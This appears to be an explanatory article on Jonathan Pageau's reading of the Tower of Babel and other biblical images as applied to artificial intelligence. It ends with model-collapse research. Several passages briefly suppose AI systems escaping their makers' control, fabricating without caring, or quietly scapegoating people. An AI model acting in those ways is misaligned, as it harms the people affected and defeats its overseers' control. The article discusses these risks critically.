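# Jonathan Pageau on artificial intelligence as a Tower of Babel

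## Pageau's symbolic method and his reading of the Babel story

Jonathan Pageau is a French-Canadian icon carver and speaker who reads current events through biblical and mythical stories. One is the Tower of Babel, in which God stops a united humanity from finishing a city and a tower. Pageau has discussed it since at least 2021, and by April 2026 he was applying it to artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Jonathan Pageau on Symbolism, Meaning, Culture, and AI* (Kumar, 2026). The comparison depends on his unusual view of symbols and his particular reading of Genesis.

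Pageau studied painting and drawing at Concordia University in Montreal in the late 1990s. He soon lost faith in contemporary art and came to Orthodox Christianity partly through its icons, according to *Jonathan Pageau*, a profile by the sacred-arts organisation Hexaemeron. He later studied Orthodox theology and iconology at the University of Sherbrooke, according to Ralston College's *Jonathan Pageau*, and he carves icons for clergy and private patrons. He reached a wider public through The Symbolic World, his YouTube channel and website, and through long conversations with his friend, the psychologist Jordan Peterson, whose fame brought him much of his English-speaking audience. He also regularly talks with John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto.

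### The story in Genesis 11

The Babel story (Genesis 11:1–9) comes not long after the flood. Everyone on earth speaks one language. A group of migrants settles on a plain in Shinar, the biblical name for Babylonia, where they bake bricks to use instead of stone, with bitumen for mortar. Then they decide to build a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens". They say they want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered over the earth.

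God comes down to look and remarks that the builders are one people with one language, that they have only begun, and that nothing they plan will now be beyond them. So he confuses their language to stop them understanding one another and scatters them over the whole earth, which is what they were building to prevent. They stop building the city, but Genesis does not describe anyone destroying the tower.

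The builders want to make a name for themselves, but the name they get is a Hebrew pun on confusion. *Problems with Language*, a commentary from Southern Methodist University, explains that "Babel" sounds like the Hebrew *balal*, to mix or confuse, whereas the Babylonians understood their city's name as something like "gate of the god".

The narrator never states exactly what the builders did wrong. The builders talk about fame and staying together, God talks about what they will be able to do next, and interpreters have explained the wrongdoing in different ways. Pageau explains it with a general theory of how things hold together.

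### What Pageau means by a symbol

In *The Recovery of Symbolism*, Pageau (2012) goes back to the Greek word for symbol, which he translates as "meeting" or "gathering". A symbol in this sense gathers a principle into something visible and takes part in what it shows. He regards the ordinary English sense, in which a symbol stands for something else as the figure on a lavatory door stands for "men", as late and thin. His main example is the Church, which he calls a symbol of Christ because it is the body of which Christ is the head. The assembly of believers therefore makes Christ present, whereas a sign would only point to him.

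Pageau draws here on Maximus the Confessor, a seventh-century Greek theologian. Maximus taught that each created thing has a *logos*, a unifying reason that comes from God, and that humans have the task of drawing all these reasons together. Pageau compares this to the radii of a circle, which get closer together as they approach the centre. He puts the idea more briefly in *The Definition of Symbolism*, where he defines symbolism as "the manner in which the world comes together in order to have meaning".

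Pageau has an argument from perception for people who do not share his theology. He set it out in February 2021 in a French podcast with Jean-Philippe Marceau, the editor of his website's blog, and Marceau published it in English in *Introduction to Symbolism* (2023). Anything a person looks at, even a drop of water on a window, contains practically endless detail, yet people see it as one thing. Something has to pick out the relevant details and bind them together, and Pageau thinks it is purpose. A chair consists of many bits of wood and fabric, but people see one object because it is for sitting on. If someone smashes it thoroughly enough, people see only bits. In *The Experience of Symbolism Is Personal, but Not Subjective*, Pageau describes the same thing happening with a half-forgotten acquaintance, whose face seems to change at the moment of recognition.

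Pageau's two main terms are multiplicity, meaning the many parts, people or events, and unity, the purpose or identity that gathers them. He pictures the relation between them as a mountain, with one purpose at the peak and more and more detail and exceptions towards the base. In the biblical story, Moses climbs the mountain, meets God and comes down with a law for the people below. Pageau reads this as an image of how any higher identity gathers and limits what lies beneath it.

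People forget most events and stories. Pageau thinks the few stories that hold attention for centuries reflect more of the pattern of reality, so a reader can use them as a map of present events. Freud and Jung treated myths as pictures of the human psyche. Pageau agrees, but also holds that the patterns are structures of reality itself, because the reality people perceive is the only one there is.

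The step is large, and the survival of old stories does not justify it. A story can last because it is easy to remember, flatters a ruler, or is repeatedly copied out by a church. Pageau's answer is in effect that nobody can compare human perception with a world outside it, so the stories have nothing further to be true to. Even his collaborator Marceau "wasn't so sure" when Pageau made the closely related argument that the world comes to exist through human consciousness. In the conversation transcribed in *Resolving the Debate* (Marceau, 2023), Marceau tried to resolve their disagreement by distinguishing several meanings of "consciousness".

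Pageau also holds that a rumour or a conspiracy theory can be false in all its facts and still show a real pattern. His reading of Babel therefore doesn't depend on whether a tower ever stood in Shinar. But it also means that a good match between the story and a present event is not, on its own, a reason to expect the event to end as the story did.

### Unity and multiplicity in a body and a town

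Pageau finds the same structure in societies. Citizens lend the state their capacity to act by working as police officers and judges and by paying taxes. In return, the state gives them unity and, with it, protection. He compares this to a person bandaging a hurt finger, because the finger takes care of the person too. Harm follows when the levels stop responding to each other. If the head ignores a sore arm for long enough, the arm develops gangrene, which can kill the whole body.

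This old comparison favours the head, because citizens, unlike fingers, have their own plans and disagree with others. An example Pageau gave the following year is more favourable to the parts.

In a conversation with Peterson and Pageau, which Peterson published as *AI: The Beast or Jerusalem?* in 2022, the chip designer Jim Keller brought up the American suburbs of the decades after the Second World War. Families got the house and yard they wanted near a good school, but then found themselves far from any shared life. Later builders put new towns around a hub with places to go and eat. Pageau replied that the problem was one of attention. A town needs what he called a subsidiary hierarchy, in which "all the levels can have room to exist". The house gives people intimacy. Parks, alleyways and meeting places give them communion, and a church is one of the places where they show that they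 are one community.

A town that loses every level except its houses becomes Keller's suburb, where, as Pageau had complained in 2021, people live beside neighbours they do not know. That is multiplicity with nothing to gather it. The same idea implies an opposite failure, though Keller and Pageau did not discuss it. A town with only a church and a public square would have no homes. In a good town, the shared places gather the households without replacing them. So when Pageau uses "unity" approvingly, he does not mean that everyone does the same thing.

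### Babel as a swing from order to chaos

Pageau's clearest account of Babel in his own words is in *Heaven and Earth*, from March 2021, in which he and Marceau go through the opening chapters of Genesis. They begin with the two poles of creation. Heaven is whatever gives form, such as names, purposes and invisible patterns. Earth is material that could become many things but is not yet any of them. The two meet when Adam names an animal. Human beings belong between the two, as gardeners who order and tend living things.

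Pageau reads the chapters that follow as a series of swings away from the middle. Adam and Eve take knowledge before God is ready to give it to them, which he calls an excess of light. Multiplicity comes back at them in its hostile form, as thorns, and they put on animal skins for protection. God makes Cain a wanderer, and Cain builds the first city. Pageau says scholars find this contradictory, but he finds it natural, since a man without a home has the strongest reason to build one. More cities follow, with tools and then weapons, until the flood covers everything.

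Pageau treats Babel as the next swing between order and chaos. He imagines Noah's descendants promising one another that their city, unlike Cain's, will hold together, and that their tower will stand above any second flood. The result is chaos again, and he concludes that the fall is a movement "from extreme order to extreme chaos". In his modern example, people in their pride tried to fill the whole earth with their own works, building a city where there should have been a garden, and some ecologists now react so strongly that they are ready to wish humanity gone.

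In Genesis, the builders say they fear being scattered and do not mention floods, so the flood-proof tower is Pageau's addition to the text. In Pageau's symbolism the two fears are closely related, because water dissolves the shape of things much as scattering dissolves a people. Still, his reading accounts for the irony of the plot, in which the builders bring about the dispersal they feared.

Pageau's reading accounts less well for God's part in the story. In Genesis, God himself says the project is going well, and the builders fail because he steps in and confuses their speech. If extreme order turned into chaos by its own nature, he would not have needed to intervene. Pageau would probably see no conflict here, because he takes God's speech to be what first gives things their order, so a divine judgement and the way the world works are much the same thing. A reader who keeps the two apart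 has more of a problem, because the text then describes an intervention and gives no general law that overcentralised projects fall apart.

### Jubilees, Pentecost and the "solution to authoritarianism"

Pageau returned to Babel in 2024 in two episodes of *Universal History*, a series he makes with Richard Rohlin, a philologist and podcaster. The name refers to an idea that Pageau (2023), in *A Universal History*, attributes to ancient peoples, that they all lived in one world and each people approached it through its own identity. Pageau (2024), in *Universal History*, introduced the first Babel episode on 26 February, and The Symbolic World (2024) released the second on 19 April. Neither episode's description mentions AI or attributes particular points to either man. In Hamilton and Pageau's *A Summary of the Principle of Universal History*, Pageau credits Rohlin with the texts and details,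 so the themes below belong to both men.

The first episode discusses the structure of the tower. Pageau's listing includes a chapter titled "A tower and a candle" but doesn't explain the candle. By his 2021 principles, a tower would be an artificial mountain, with many bricks at the bottom and a single point at the top. The people of Shinar build this summit themselves, whereas Moses receives the law on a natural mountain.

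The episode then moves from Genesis to the Book of Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis and part of Exodus from the second century BCE. Its version of Babel is more violent. The builders announce that they will climb into heaven, and they work for forty-three years before God sends a great wind that throws the tower down. The episode's chapters "The Fall of the Tower" and "The breath of God" fit this version better than the one in Genesis, where the building stops but the tower doesn't fall. The wind also links the story to Pentecost in Acts 2, when a sound like a rushing wind fills a house in Jerusalem and the apostles begin to speak in other languages.

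The second episode explains why Pentecost belongs in a discussion of Genesis. Pentecost is the Greek name of a Jewish harvest feast, the Feast of Weeks or First Fruits. In Jubilees, Noah keeps this feast after the flood, his descendants drop it when he dies, the tower is built, and Abraham later takes the feast up again. The Symbolic World describes the feast as a structure for "communion between heaven and earth" and for unity and multiplicity, and one chapter is titled "The Idolatrous Tower of Babel". Idolatry is a familiar theme in Orthodox treatments of the story. In *Fall of Man Part 3*, an episode of a podcast to which Pageau refers his listeners, Damick and De Young (2022) present Babel as the event that secured the rule of dark powers over mankind.

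Pageau's 2021 remarks on sacrifice suggest how a feast could unite people in a way that a tower cannot. He says that people send part of an offering up as smoke, and part of it comes back down as food, which they share and which makes them one body. At Babel, all the effort goes upward, and God comes down only to stop the work.

In Acts, "each one heard them speaking in his own language" at Pentecost, as quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Pentecost and the Freedom From Babel*. The foreigners in the crowd understand without learning a common language, so Pentecost reverses the confusion of Babel but keeps the variety of languages. The first episode ends on this point, in a chapter Pageau calls "A Reverse of the curse of Babel".

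In his description of that episode, Pageau also promises "the solution to authoritarianism", which he mentions right after Pentecost but doesn't explain. He most likely means a unity that people can enter in their own languages, as the households of his good town share a common life without giving up their own. As political advice this is incomplete. Christians understand Pentecost as a gift of the Holy Spirit, which no government can arrange, and the story contains no rule for dividing power or for removing a ruler who abuses it. But readers can use the story to ask whether any project said to unite people lets them keep their own speech and purposes.

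## Where Pageau compares AI to Babel

Pageau was discussing AI at length by November 2022, but his earliest known comparisons of it to Babel are in a podcast episode from April 2026 and a lecture that May. Before that he used other biblical images for AI, usually pairing one of technology that people worship with one of technology in its proper place. His own words from 2022 and 2023 are in transcripts, but the written accounts of the 2026 talks come mostly from hosts and organisers, who name the stories he told and explain little about how he used them.

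### The beast and the heavenly Jerusalem

Pageau spoke with Jim Keller before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The conversation took place before 25 November 2022, which Peterson mentions at the end as a future date. Keller expected most people's best friends to be AIs within five or ten years. Pageau asked why anyone would want to make something that could replace them, and wondered whether the builders were trying to build a god.

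Late in the conversation Pageau offered two images from Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. In one, a dragon makes a beast, the beast makes an image of itself, and the image speaks. The speaking image mesmerises people so much that they end up worshipping the beast. He stressed that "there's a beast controlling [the image] and making it speak."

Pageau shortened the story in Revelation 13, where a second beast tells the people of the earth to make the image and then gives it breath. The longer version suits his argument rather well, because the people who worship the image also built it.

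The image also fits Pageau's view, which he had been pressing on Keller for much of the conversation, that AI is an extension of human intelligence because people decide which answers count as good when they train a model. Keller offered AlphaGo as a counterexample. The program learned to play the board game Go better than any human, partly by playing against itself and learning from the moves that won. Pageau replied that AlphaGo's experiments were still aimed at winning the game, a goal people had given it.

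Pageau was right about where the goal came from, but people can set a goal without controlling everything a system does to reach it. He knew of this worry and asked Keller about a "nightmare" in which AI builds and programs itself with no connection to human purposes. Still, he tended to see AI as increasing the power of whoever controls it. The image of the beast expresses that view, but it does little to explain a machine that escapes its makers' control.

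The other image is the heavenly Jerusalem, a city that comes down from heaven with a garden at its centre. The kings of the earth bring the glory of the nations into it. Pageau described this as technology that serves human flourishing, with the artificial serving the natural.

A reader can easily contrast Jerusalem with Babel, though Pageau did not mention Babel here. People build Babel upwards to make a name for themselves, while Jerusalem comes down to them as a gift and many nations contribute to it.

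Keller also preferred Jerusalem, but for a different reason. He thought a single voice telling everyone what to do would be dull, and that more intelligence would produce more variety. Pageau thought the outcome would depend on what people worship, because that would shape their technology. By worship he meant what people attend to and care for most. He worried that people had begun to worship their own desires, so that the image of the beast was "closer to what will manifest itself". Yet he believed the story would end happily, perhaps after people had gone through hell.

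### The golden calf and the tabernacle

Pageau developed the idea of worship in a 2023 conversation with Jacob Howland, a scholar of ancient philosophy and then provost of the University of Austin. That October, Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* recommended the conversation as clearer than most discussion of AI. The transcript on the website Petersonsphere doesn't label the speakers, but the replies usually make it clear who is talking.

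Pageau takes the new pair of images from Exodus. On Mount Sinai, God gives Moses instructions for the tabernacle, the tent that will serve as Israel's sanctuary. The people below lose patience and get Moses's brother Aaron to make them a golden calf. Pageau treats both objects as technology. He calls the tabernacle a "microcosm of civilization", with gold, silver and bronze arranged in a hierarchy and the whole directed towards God. With the calf, people worship the work of their own hands. By putting a metal animal above themselves, they also reverse the task God gave Adam, who named the animals and stood above them.

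Howland added that the Israelites made the golden calf from jewellery they had brought out of Egypt, and that this gold was supposed to adorn the tabernacle. He suggested that the story might therefore answer the question of how to reorient technology, and Pageau agreed that this was a strong insight.

In Revelation, the beast is evil before anyone makes its image. In Exodus, the same people could have made either object from the same gold, so the metal and the skill are not to blame. This is close to Pageau's stated position. He told Howland that he was not against technology, and gave medicine and a crutch made for another person as examples of technology that helps people. He objected to people using technology to make themselves more powerful when hardly anyone asks what the power is for.

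Pageau's pairing of the golden calf and the tabernacle is more useful for raising the question of which one an AI system resembles than for answering it, because the two are hard to tell apart before the work is finished. In Exodus, God supplies the plans for the tabernacle, so the reader knows which is which. Nobody has such plans for a language model, and a company may sincerely believe that its product serves humanity.

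Pageau's one concrete reason to think of AI as an idol was that people have to feed it. Poorly paid workers sit in offices all day marking a system's output as good or bad, or watching horrible material so that software can learn to catch it. Internet users do a little of the same work when they pick out traffic lights to prove they are human. Pageau called this "farming intelligence from humans" and pictured a monster eating people's attention. Howland remarked that the biblical God feeds people, while pagan gods feed on them.

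Pageau also predicted that ChatGPT would "eat its own children", getting worse as it took in more text written by AI. So far this hasn't happened, and language models have improved greatly since 2023. His point about the workers doesn't depend on this prediction, because people supplied the judgements either way.

The Tower of Babel comes up twice in the conversation, and Howland is evidently the one who mentions it both times. He first compared the tower to Dante's Satan, who is stuck in ice at the bottom of hell and, by one translator's calculation, rises a thousand feet above the ice. Pageau replied with the golden calf, Cain's city and Prometheus, the Greek Titan who stole fire from the gods for humans. Later Howland recalled John Milton's remark in *Paradise Lost* that human works such as Babel are nothing compared with what the fallen angels built in hell. Pageau did not take up the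 subject of Babel either time.

The notes to Pageau's 2023 interview on the podcast Counterflow mention the "demonic aspects" of AI but not Babel. Pageau's chapter list for his first Babel episode in 2024 has no chapter on AI or technology.

### The comparison in 2026

Kumar published the first account that links AI to Babel on 18 April 2026, for an episode of Imad Jack Karam's The IJK Podcast. According to Kumar, Pageau presents AI as part of an old human pattern of ambition and power, including the temptation to "rebuild reality on purely human terms". Kumar then connects this pattern to Babel, which he describes as a drive towards "total systems, unified control, and technological transcendence", often without wisdom or proper order.

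Kumar attributes the first idea to Pageau by name, but not the second. He lists "Technology, AI, and Babel as a modern pattern" among the episode's topics, so the conversation very probably included the comparison. But the phrase about total systems and unified control may be Kumar's own summary, so it isn't safe to quote as Pageau's.

Three weeks later, Pageau used Babel in a lecture. He gave it at a symposium in Savannah on 9 May, where the other main speakers were Iain McGilchrist, known for his work on the divided brain, and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (Ralston College, *AI and the Battle for the Soul*, 2026). Pageau's title was "Whom Does AI Serve?", with a subtitle about sacrifice in the digital age. The college released the lecture on 23 July with a description (*AI and the Battle for the Soul with Jonathan Pageau*, 2026).

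The college's account is better evidence than Kumar's because the college says Pageau himself makes his case through Babel. He also uses Prometheus, the Holy Grail and Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children. The college says the lecture concerned the ends of technological power, the sacrifices people make for it, and what inventions reveal about their makers, but does not say which story he used to make each point.

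The Grail presumably goes with the question in the title, and Moloch with sacrifice. The college's list of works that came up in the lecture includes *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who uses the god's name for competitions in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep pace and ends up worse off. Babel probably belongs with Prometheus, as a story of people reaching for something that is not theirs to take. But Pageau could equally have read it as he did in 2021, as a swing from extreme order to chaos.

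The two accounts cover some parts of the Genesis story much better than others. Kumar's "unified control" matches the builders' wish to stay together in one city, and his "technological transcendence" matches a tower with its top in the heavens. Prometheus also suggests overreach. The accounts therefore give some support for including joint effort and overreach in the comparison with AI, though in other people's words rather than Pageau's.

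Neither account mentions the single language, so the argument that AI is Babel because it gives the world one language again does not come from either one. The omission is surprising because the single language seems like the easiest part of the story to apply to a language model, which can learn from text in many languages and translate between them. Howland brought up automatic translation in 2023 as an example of how human skills decay, and Pageau replied by talking about ChatGPT consuming its own output.

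The scattering is also missing. Pageau has connected technology with disorder elsewhere, but in the transcripts he uses other images to do so. The accounts of his 2026 talks don't connect AI with Pentecost either. In his earlier talks about AI, the hopeful images are the heavenly Jerusalem and the tabernacle.

Pageau also discussed AI in other ways that spring. On 4 May, in *Symbolism Happens*, Pageau (2026) discussed the news that OpenAI's models kept using words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" where they did not belong. He used the episode to explain how symbolic patterns emerge "even in something like artificial intelligence".

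### The Grail question and Pageau's advice

The title of the Savannah lecture adapts a question from medieval romance. In Chrétien de Troyes's twelfth-century poem *Perceval*, a young knight dines with a wounded king and sees a grail, a rich serving dish, carried past him several times. He wants to know whom it serves but keeps quiet because a teacher has warned him against talking too much. He later learns that asking would have healed the king. Perceval watches something marvellous go by without asking what it is for, and Pageau had complained to Howland of the same mistake.

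Pageau returned to the question in June 2026 at the conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (ARC), which Jordan Peterson helped to found. According to ARC's description of the video, reproduced on Video Highlight's page for *You’ll stop using ChatGPT after listening to this* (2026), he closed the second day by asking of AI, "Who does it serve?"

Video Highlight has an automatic summary of the rest of the speech, but it spells Moloch "Moolak" and is best treated as a rough guide. It includes the legend that the medieval scholar Albert the Great had a bronze head, which in the usual telling could speak, and the story of the knight Balin, who commits murder as a guest in the Grail castle and brings ruin on the kingdom. In the speech, the Grail apparently stood for abundance and the Holy Lance for power, as two sides of technology. Neither the summary nor ARC's description mentions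 Babel.

In September, Pageau (2026) raised a similar question in the notes to *Technological Madness*, his podcast episode with Christian Roy. He asked whether technology still serves a meaningful purpose or whether people have begun to serve it. The episode is about Jacques Ellul, a French thinker who argued that modern societies pursue efficiency for its own sake. The notes present Ellul's Christian idea of "non-power" as a way out. Non-power means choosing not to use an ability one has, so it differs from weakness.

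Most of Pageau's practical advice is on a smaller scale. In 2022 he told Keller that people needed to orient their desires before they pursued such extreme power. A year later, according to the Petersonsphere transcript, he told Howland that people should go to church, spend time with family, and be a loving father and a friend. He admitted that this sounded "almost kitschy", but recommended it because, he said, habits that came naturally a thousand years ago now take deliberate effort. He expected some people to form communities off the grid and thought they probably should, but he wanted to keep "one foot in the matrix" and said he did not know when it would be time to leave. The automatic summary of the ARC speech includes similar advice about education in the arts, training the memory, and spiritual practice.

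A person can follow this advice without waiting for a government or a company to act, and it may well protect a family from the habits Pageau dislikes. But he also told Howland that life at the human scale was the only thing that could "reverberate" through society, and he did not explain how it would reach the people building AI. In 2022 he had described them as moving towards danger "almost without being able to stop it", with large rewards for whoever got there first. A developer who practised non-power in that race would give up an advantage that a less scrupulous rival could take.

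## Why Pageau expects central control and disorder together

Pageau expects AI to bring both tighter control from above and more disorder below, though the two seem incompatible. His argument for why they go together is spread across his talks with Keller in 2022 and Howland in 2023, and a long discussion with Vervaeke and the philosopher D. C. Schindler, The Symbolic World's *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

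### Garments of skin

In Genesis 3, God clothes Adam and Eve in animal skins before sending them out of the garden. Pageau treats these "garments of skin" as the pattern for all technology. The skins let people live in a world that has become hostile. But they come from dead animals, and people who rely on them venture further into danger and are weaker without them.

Pageau's favourite example is a lighter. His ancestors could make fire with a string and a bow, but slowly. He can do it with his thumb, which makes him "a million times more powerful" than they were, but if he lost the lighter in a winter forest he would probably die of cold. He told Howland in the 2023 conversation on Petersonsphere that information works the same way. He has access to more of it than all his ancestors together, but he doesn't have to remember any of it. The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*,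 which the two men discussed, where a god offers the king of Egypt writing as an aid to memory and the king answers that it will make people forgetful.

Howland pointed out that whole societies now depend on technology in this way, because no single person could reproduce the conditions of modern life. This dependence could lead to control, since whoever supplies something people cannot do without has power over them. The lighter example doesn't show this, because many firms make lighters and none has gained such power by selling them. Dependence can lead to central control only if a few suppliers have something that others can't easily copy, and Pageau and Keller disagreed about whether AI would remain hard to copy.

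### The genie and the million dollars

Pageau also thinks that power makes desires grow. He asked Howland to imagine a man struggling to manage a small fault, and then to imagine giving him a million dollars. The money lets the fault grow. Pageau links this to the garments of skin, which an Orthodox reading takes to be the mortal body with all its appetites. In his view, adding technology is like adding more body, so the appetites grow along with the strength. He thinks it is no accident that the internet developed towards pornography and the military.

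In the 2022 conversation that Peterson published, Pageau said people have "secret desires" they don't fully know. He compared AI to the genie in the lamp, which grants the wish along with everything the wisher failed to see in it. His example was an AI friend who is nicer and more caring than any human friend.

Keller thought boredom would solve the problem. He said that a young person with unlimited drink will be falling down drunk for six months and then get over it, and that a friend who always agrees will get dull. Peterson supported him with research finding that couples who exchange more than eleven positive remarks for every negative one are heading for divorce. But Keller then described a better AI friend, one that shared its owner's interests and was good company, and boredom would not protect anyone from that. Pageau replied that he did not want to undo abundance, but had noticed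 that it brought "a kind of nihilism" once people could satisfy their desires easily enough.

### Mammon

Pageau thinks developers keep going despite a plain danger because of mammon, the New Testament's word for wealth as a master that people serve instead of God. In the 2024 discussion, which Petersonsphere also transcribes, he said that companies were rushing to put AI into use for fear of coming last, and that the huge sums involved made him suspect greed was really in charge. He mentioned Elon Musk, who had called OpenAI the most dangerous thing in the world and then started building his own AI, Grok.

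Pageau calls such a force a transpersonal agency, meaning a purpose that acts through many people but that none of them controls. He also gives the examples of an arms race and Facebook. He says Facebook's staff wanted to keep people on the site to see advertisements, and unknowingly ended up subjecting them to rage.

Ordinary rivalry between companies could keep the race going without a spirit driving it. Pageau knows that talk of gods will sound "freaky" to secular listeners, and he offers them "motivations and patterns of intelligence" instead. The religious language adds the idea that people are serving a purpose they never chose, in which case warning them one at a time will do little good.

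Vervaeke accepted most of this and brought up Moloch himself. But he denied that the warnings reached nobody, since people inside AI companies were already working with him. He also thought financial incentives might eventually favour safety, because mistakes will cost more as systems become more powerful, and investors will want systems that can correct themselves. Later he gave the example of nuclear weapons, which rival states managed to restrain. Schindler, apparently, replied that the same states had gone on making their weapons more destructive, and Vervaeke answered with the arms-control treaties that reduced them. The example supports both sides, since governments can slow a race by agreement but may still have every reason to look for a way round it.

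### Who holds the keys

Pageau told Keller in 2022 that some people "hold the keys" to what others see through search engines, and that people at Google were using that power to steer attention towards their own ideology. He said a company could also train an AI to find hate speech and act on it at once. This kind of policing, he said, was already spreading from social media into payments, and people were losing their bank accounts.

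Keller answered with the history of computing. Early computers were so big and expensive that only corporations had them. Then the personal computer arrived, and someone who obtained a government document could put it online for 100,000 people to read. Smartphones brought a similar but smaller revolution, and the companies that dominated in the 1960s no longer do. Keller expected the cost of AI to fall so fast that people would soon have their own. These AIs would remove advertisements from the internet, compare fifteen versions of a news story, and show how each one was slanted. He thought attempts to erase a fact would fail because a thousand other copies would remain.

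He also trusted people to adapt. "In aggregate, we mostly self-regulate," he said. Countries had lived with atomic bombs since the 1940s without destroying one another. Society could decide that advertising should no longer pay for technology platforms, much as it had at times banned alcohol. Companies that fired someone because 10,000 strangers were angry online would learn within about five years to ignore such anger.

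Pageau accepted that access would spread, but replied that "the increasing power always creates the two at the same time", meaning central control and disorder. As more people get access, he argued, others react by tightening control, and the waves get bigger as the power grows. In George Orwell's *1984*, officials have to alter old newspapers and photographs to change the record of the past. Pageau said that someone can now do it with a click because people keep their facts online. He couldn't see how decentralisation would win.

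Keller's own examples partly support Pageau's view. Amazon let any small shop reach customers everywhere, and then began to control the flow of information between them. Apple opened an App Store that anyone could sell in, and takes 30 per cent. But Keller thought customers would eventually ask why they put up with this, and he noted that European regulators had already stepped in. He also said that Microsoft had made a fortune from the personal computer without telling people much about what to do with it. Keller and Pageau largely agreed that openness attracts control, but disagreed about whether the control stays partial and whether people can push it back. Keller supported his position on this with actual cases, while Pageau relied mostly on a pattern.

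### The beast that kills the whore

Pageau made a stronger claim to Howland the following year, that AI "has to transform into surveillance and control" whether many people have it or only a few. He had talked to developers he called "cowboys", who wanted to put a powerful AI in everyone's phone so that nobody could dominate anyone else. He understood the appeal but thought the plan would fail, because terrorists and punk rockers would have the AI too, and the authorities would respond with surveillance. If the cowboys lost and AI stayed in a few hands, he expected those few to use it for control anyway.

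Pageau takes his image for this from Revelation 17, where a woman called the great whore rides a scarlet beast. The beast and its ten horns later turn on her, strip her, eat her flesh and burn her. Pageau takes the woman to mean licence and mixture, with everyone indulging every desire, and the beast to mean civilisation and its machinery. In his account, the machinery supports the indulgence for a while, but then communities and people's mental health break down. The people in control gain nothing from anarchy, so they use the same technology to hold everything together by force, and the machinery becomes what Pageau calls "hard steel".

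Pageau read Babel in 2021 as extreme order turning into extreme chaos, whereas in his reading of Revelation chaos brings on extreme order. If both readings are right, each extreme leads to the other, so he can forecast both tyranny and breakdown without contradicting himself. Revelation also names the woman Babylon, the same city as Babel. Pageau didn't mention the name to Howland, but his discussion of her is the closest his earlier talk about AI comes to the story in Genesis.

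Pageau's forecast is much less certain than he made it sound, because it depends on how much harm one person can do with a pocket AI and whether everyone else can use the same tools for defence. The risk of a terrorist getting help to make a weapon is a good reason to strictly control that kind of help, but a punk rocker with a chatbot is hardly a reason to watch the whole population. Pageau also didn't consider that governments can restrict a few dangerous uses or make companies liable for the damage.

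Howland found the forecast convincing but objected to the word "solution" in politics, which he described as constant renegotiation. Pageau evidently agreed, comparing politics to a living organism that people push a little one way and then the other. That description allows more than one outcome.

### Vervaeke's silicon sages

Keller hoped people would keep AI in check, while Vervaeke wanted to change what the machines care about. He argued that intelligence alone doesn't make anything rational. A rational being has to care about the truth in order to notice and correct its own self-deception. Language models make things up and don't care that they do. Vervaeke thinks nothing can care about information unless it has to look after itself, as living things do, so a rational machine would need something like artificial life.

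He did not predict that anyone would build a machine able to transcend itself, but said people would reach thresholds at which they had to decide whether to. If they went ahead, fixed rules would fail because the machine would outgrow them. People would have to mentor such machines as they mentor children, and orient them towards what is true, good and beautiful. He summarized this as aligning them to God instead of to us. The machines would then see that, however powerful they became, they were tiny beside the complexity of reality, and he hoped this would make them humble.

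Vervaeke saw three possible results. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail, which would show people what is special about human beings. Or they might become enlightened and leave, which he thought least likely. He called those that stayed "Silicon Sages" to make clear that they should not be gods.

Pageau objected that whatever people make derives from their own consciousness. Children come out of human nature, he argued, but people construct machines, so a machine can only increase somebody's power or live as a parasite on human minds. He also doubted that a sage would resemble these AI systems, because truly wise people are nearly invisible, while the systems have enormous reach and a lot of money behind them. His daughter had received a survey from the Quebec government asking students whether they would tell their problems to an AI counsellor,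 since it would have no human prejudices. Pageau thought the students would really be submitting to whoever controlled the counsellor, as people do with the speaking image of the beast.

Vervaeke answered that parents make their children too, biologically and culturally, and that a good teacher is glad when his students surpass him. When Schindler questioned whether anyone could build real intelligence, Vervaeke replied that for a long time only living things could fly, but nobody would say that a plane merely simulates flight.

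Pageau then grounded his objection in his theory of symbols, which holds that unity "is given, it cannot be made". Someone building a car already has its purpose in mind and gathers the parts to serve it, and hunters become a group because they are all after the same lion. With AI, he said, people are building a giant body without knowing what purpose will come to live in it. In terms of his mountain, they are piling up the base and hoping a peak will appear. Vervaeke agreed that nobody knew the purpose, but he noted that each human being is already a society of billions of living things, so perhaps unity can emerge from below under the right constraints.

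Pageau's comparison of language models to ancient divination suggests that a machine derived entirely from people could still escape its owners' control. In both, he said, people generate something partly random and judge the results, which draws out patterns hidden in human language. One of these patterns is scapegoating, so a society that lets AI make its decisions might begin choosing victims without anyone noticing why. Central control and disorder would then occur together, because a company could have sole control over access to its system and still not control what the system does.

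### Did ChatGPT eat its own children?

Researchers have tested one of Pageau's claims, his prediction to Howland that ChatGPT would get worse by consuming its own output. He believed OpenAI had stopped feeding it new text for this reason, but would have to resume if it wanted the program to keep up with events. Pageau named the published conversation *Technological Cannibalism* (2023) after the idea.

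Computer scientists call the effect model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

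They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Then they had the model write a new collection of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process.

The later models got worse when Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that, in a 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in each round.

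That second result matters because older internet data remains available when companies train new models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when model output replaces the old data and when it is added to it. They trained a series of small models from scratch on simple children's stories. The smallest started with a loss (another measure of prediction error) of 1.82. Its loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth round and 2.91 by the tenth when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but fell slightly, to 1.74 by the fourth round, when the new stories were added to the old ones.

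The growing amount of text was only part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the data but increased the amount to match, the loss still rose to 2.18.

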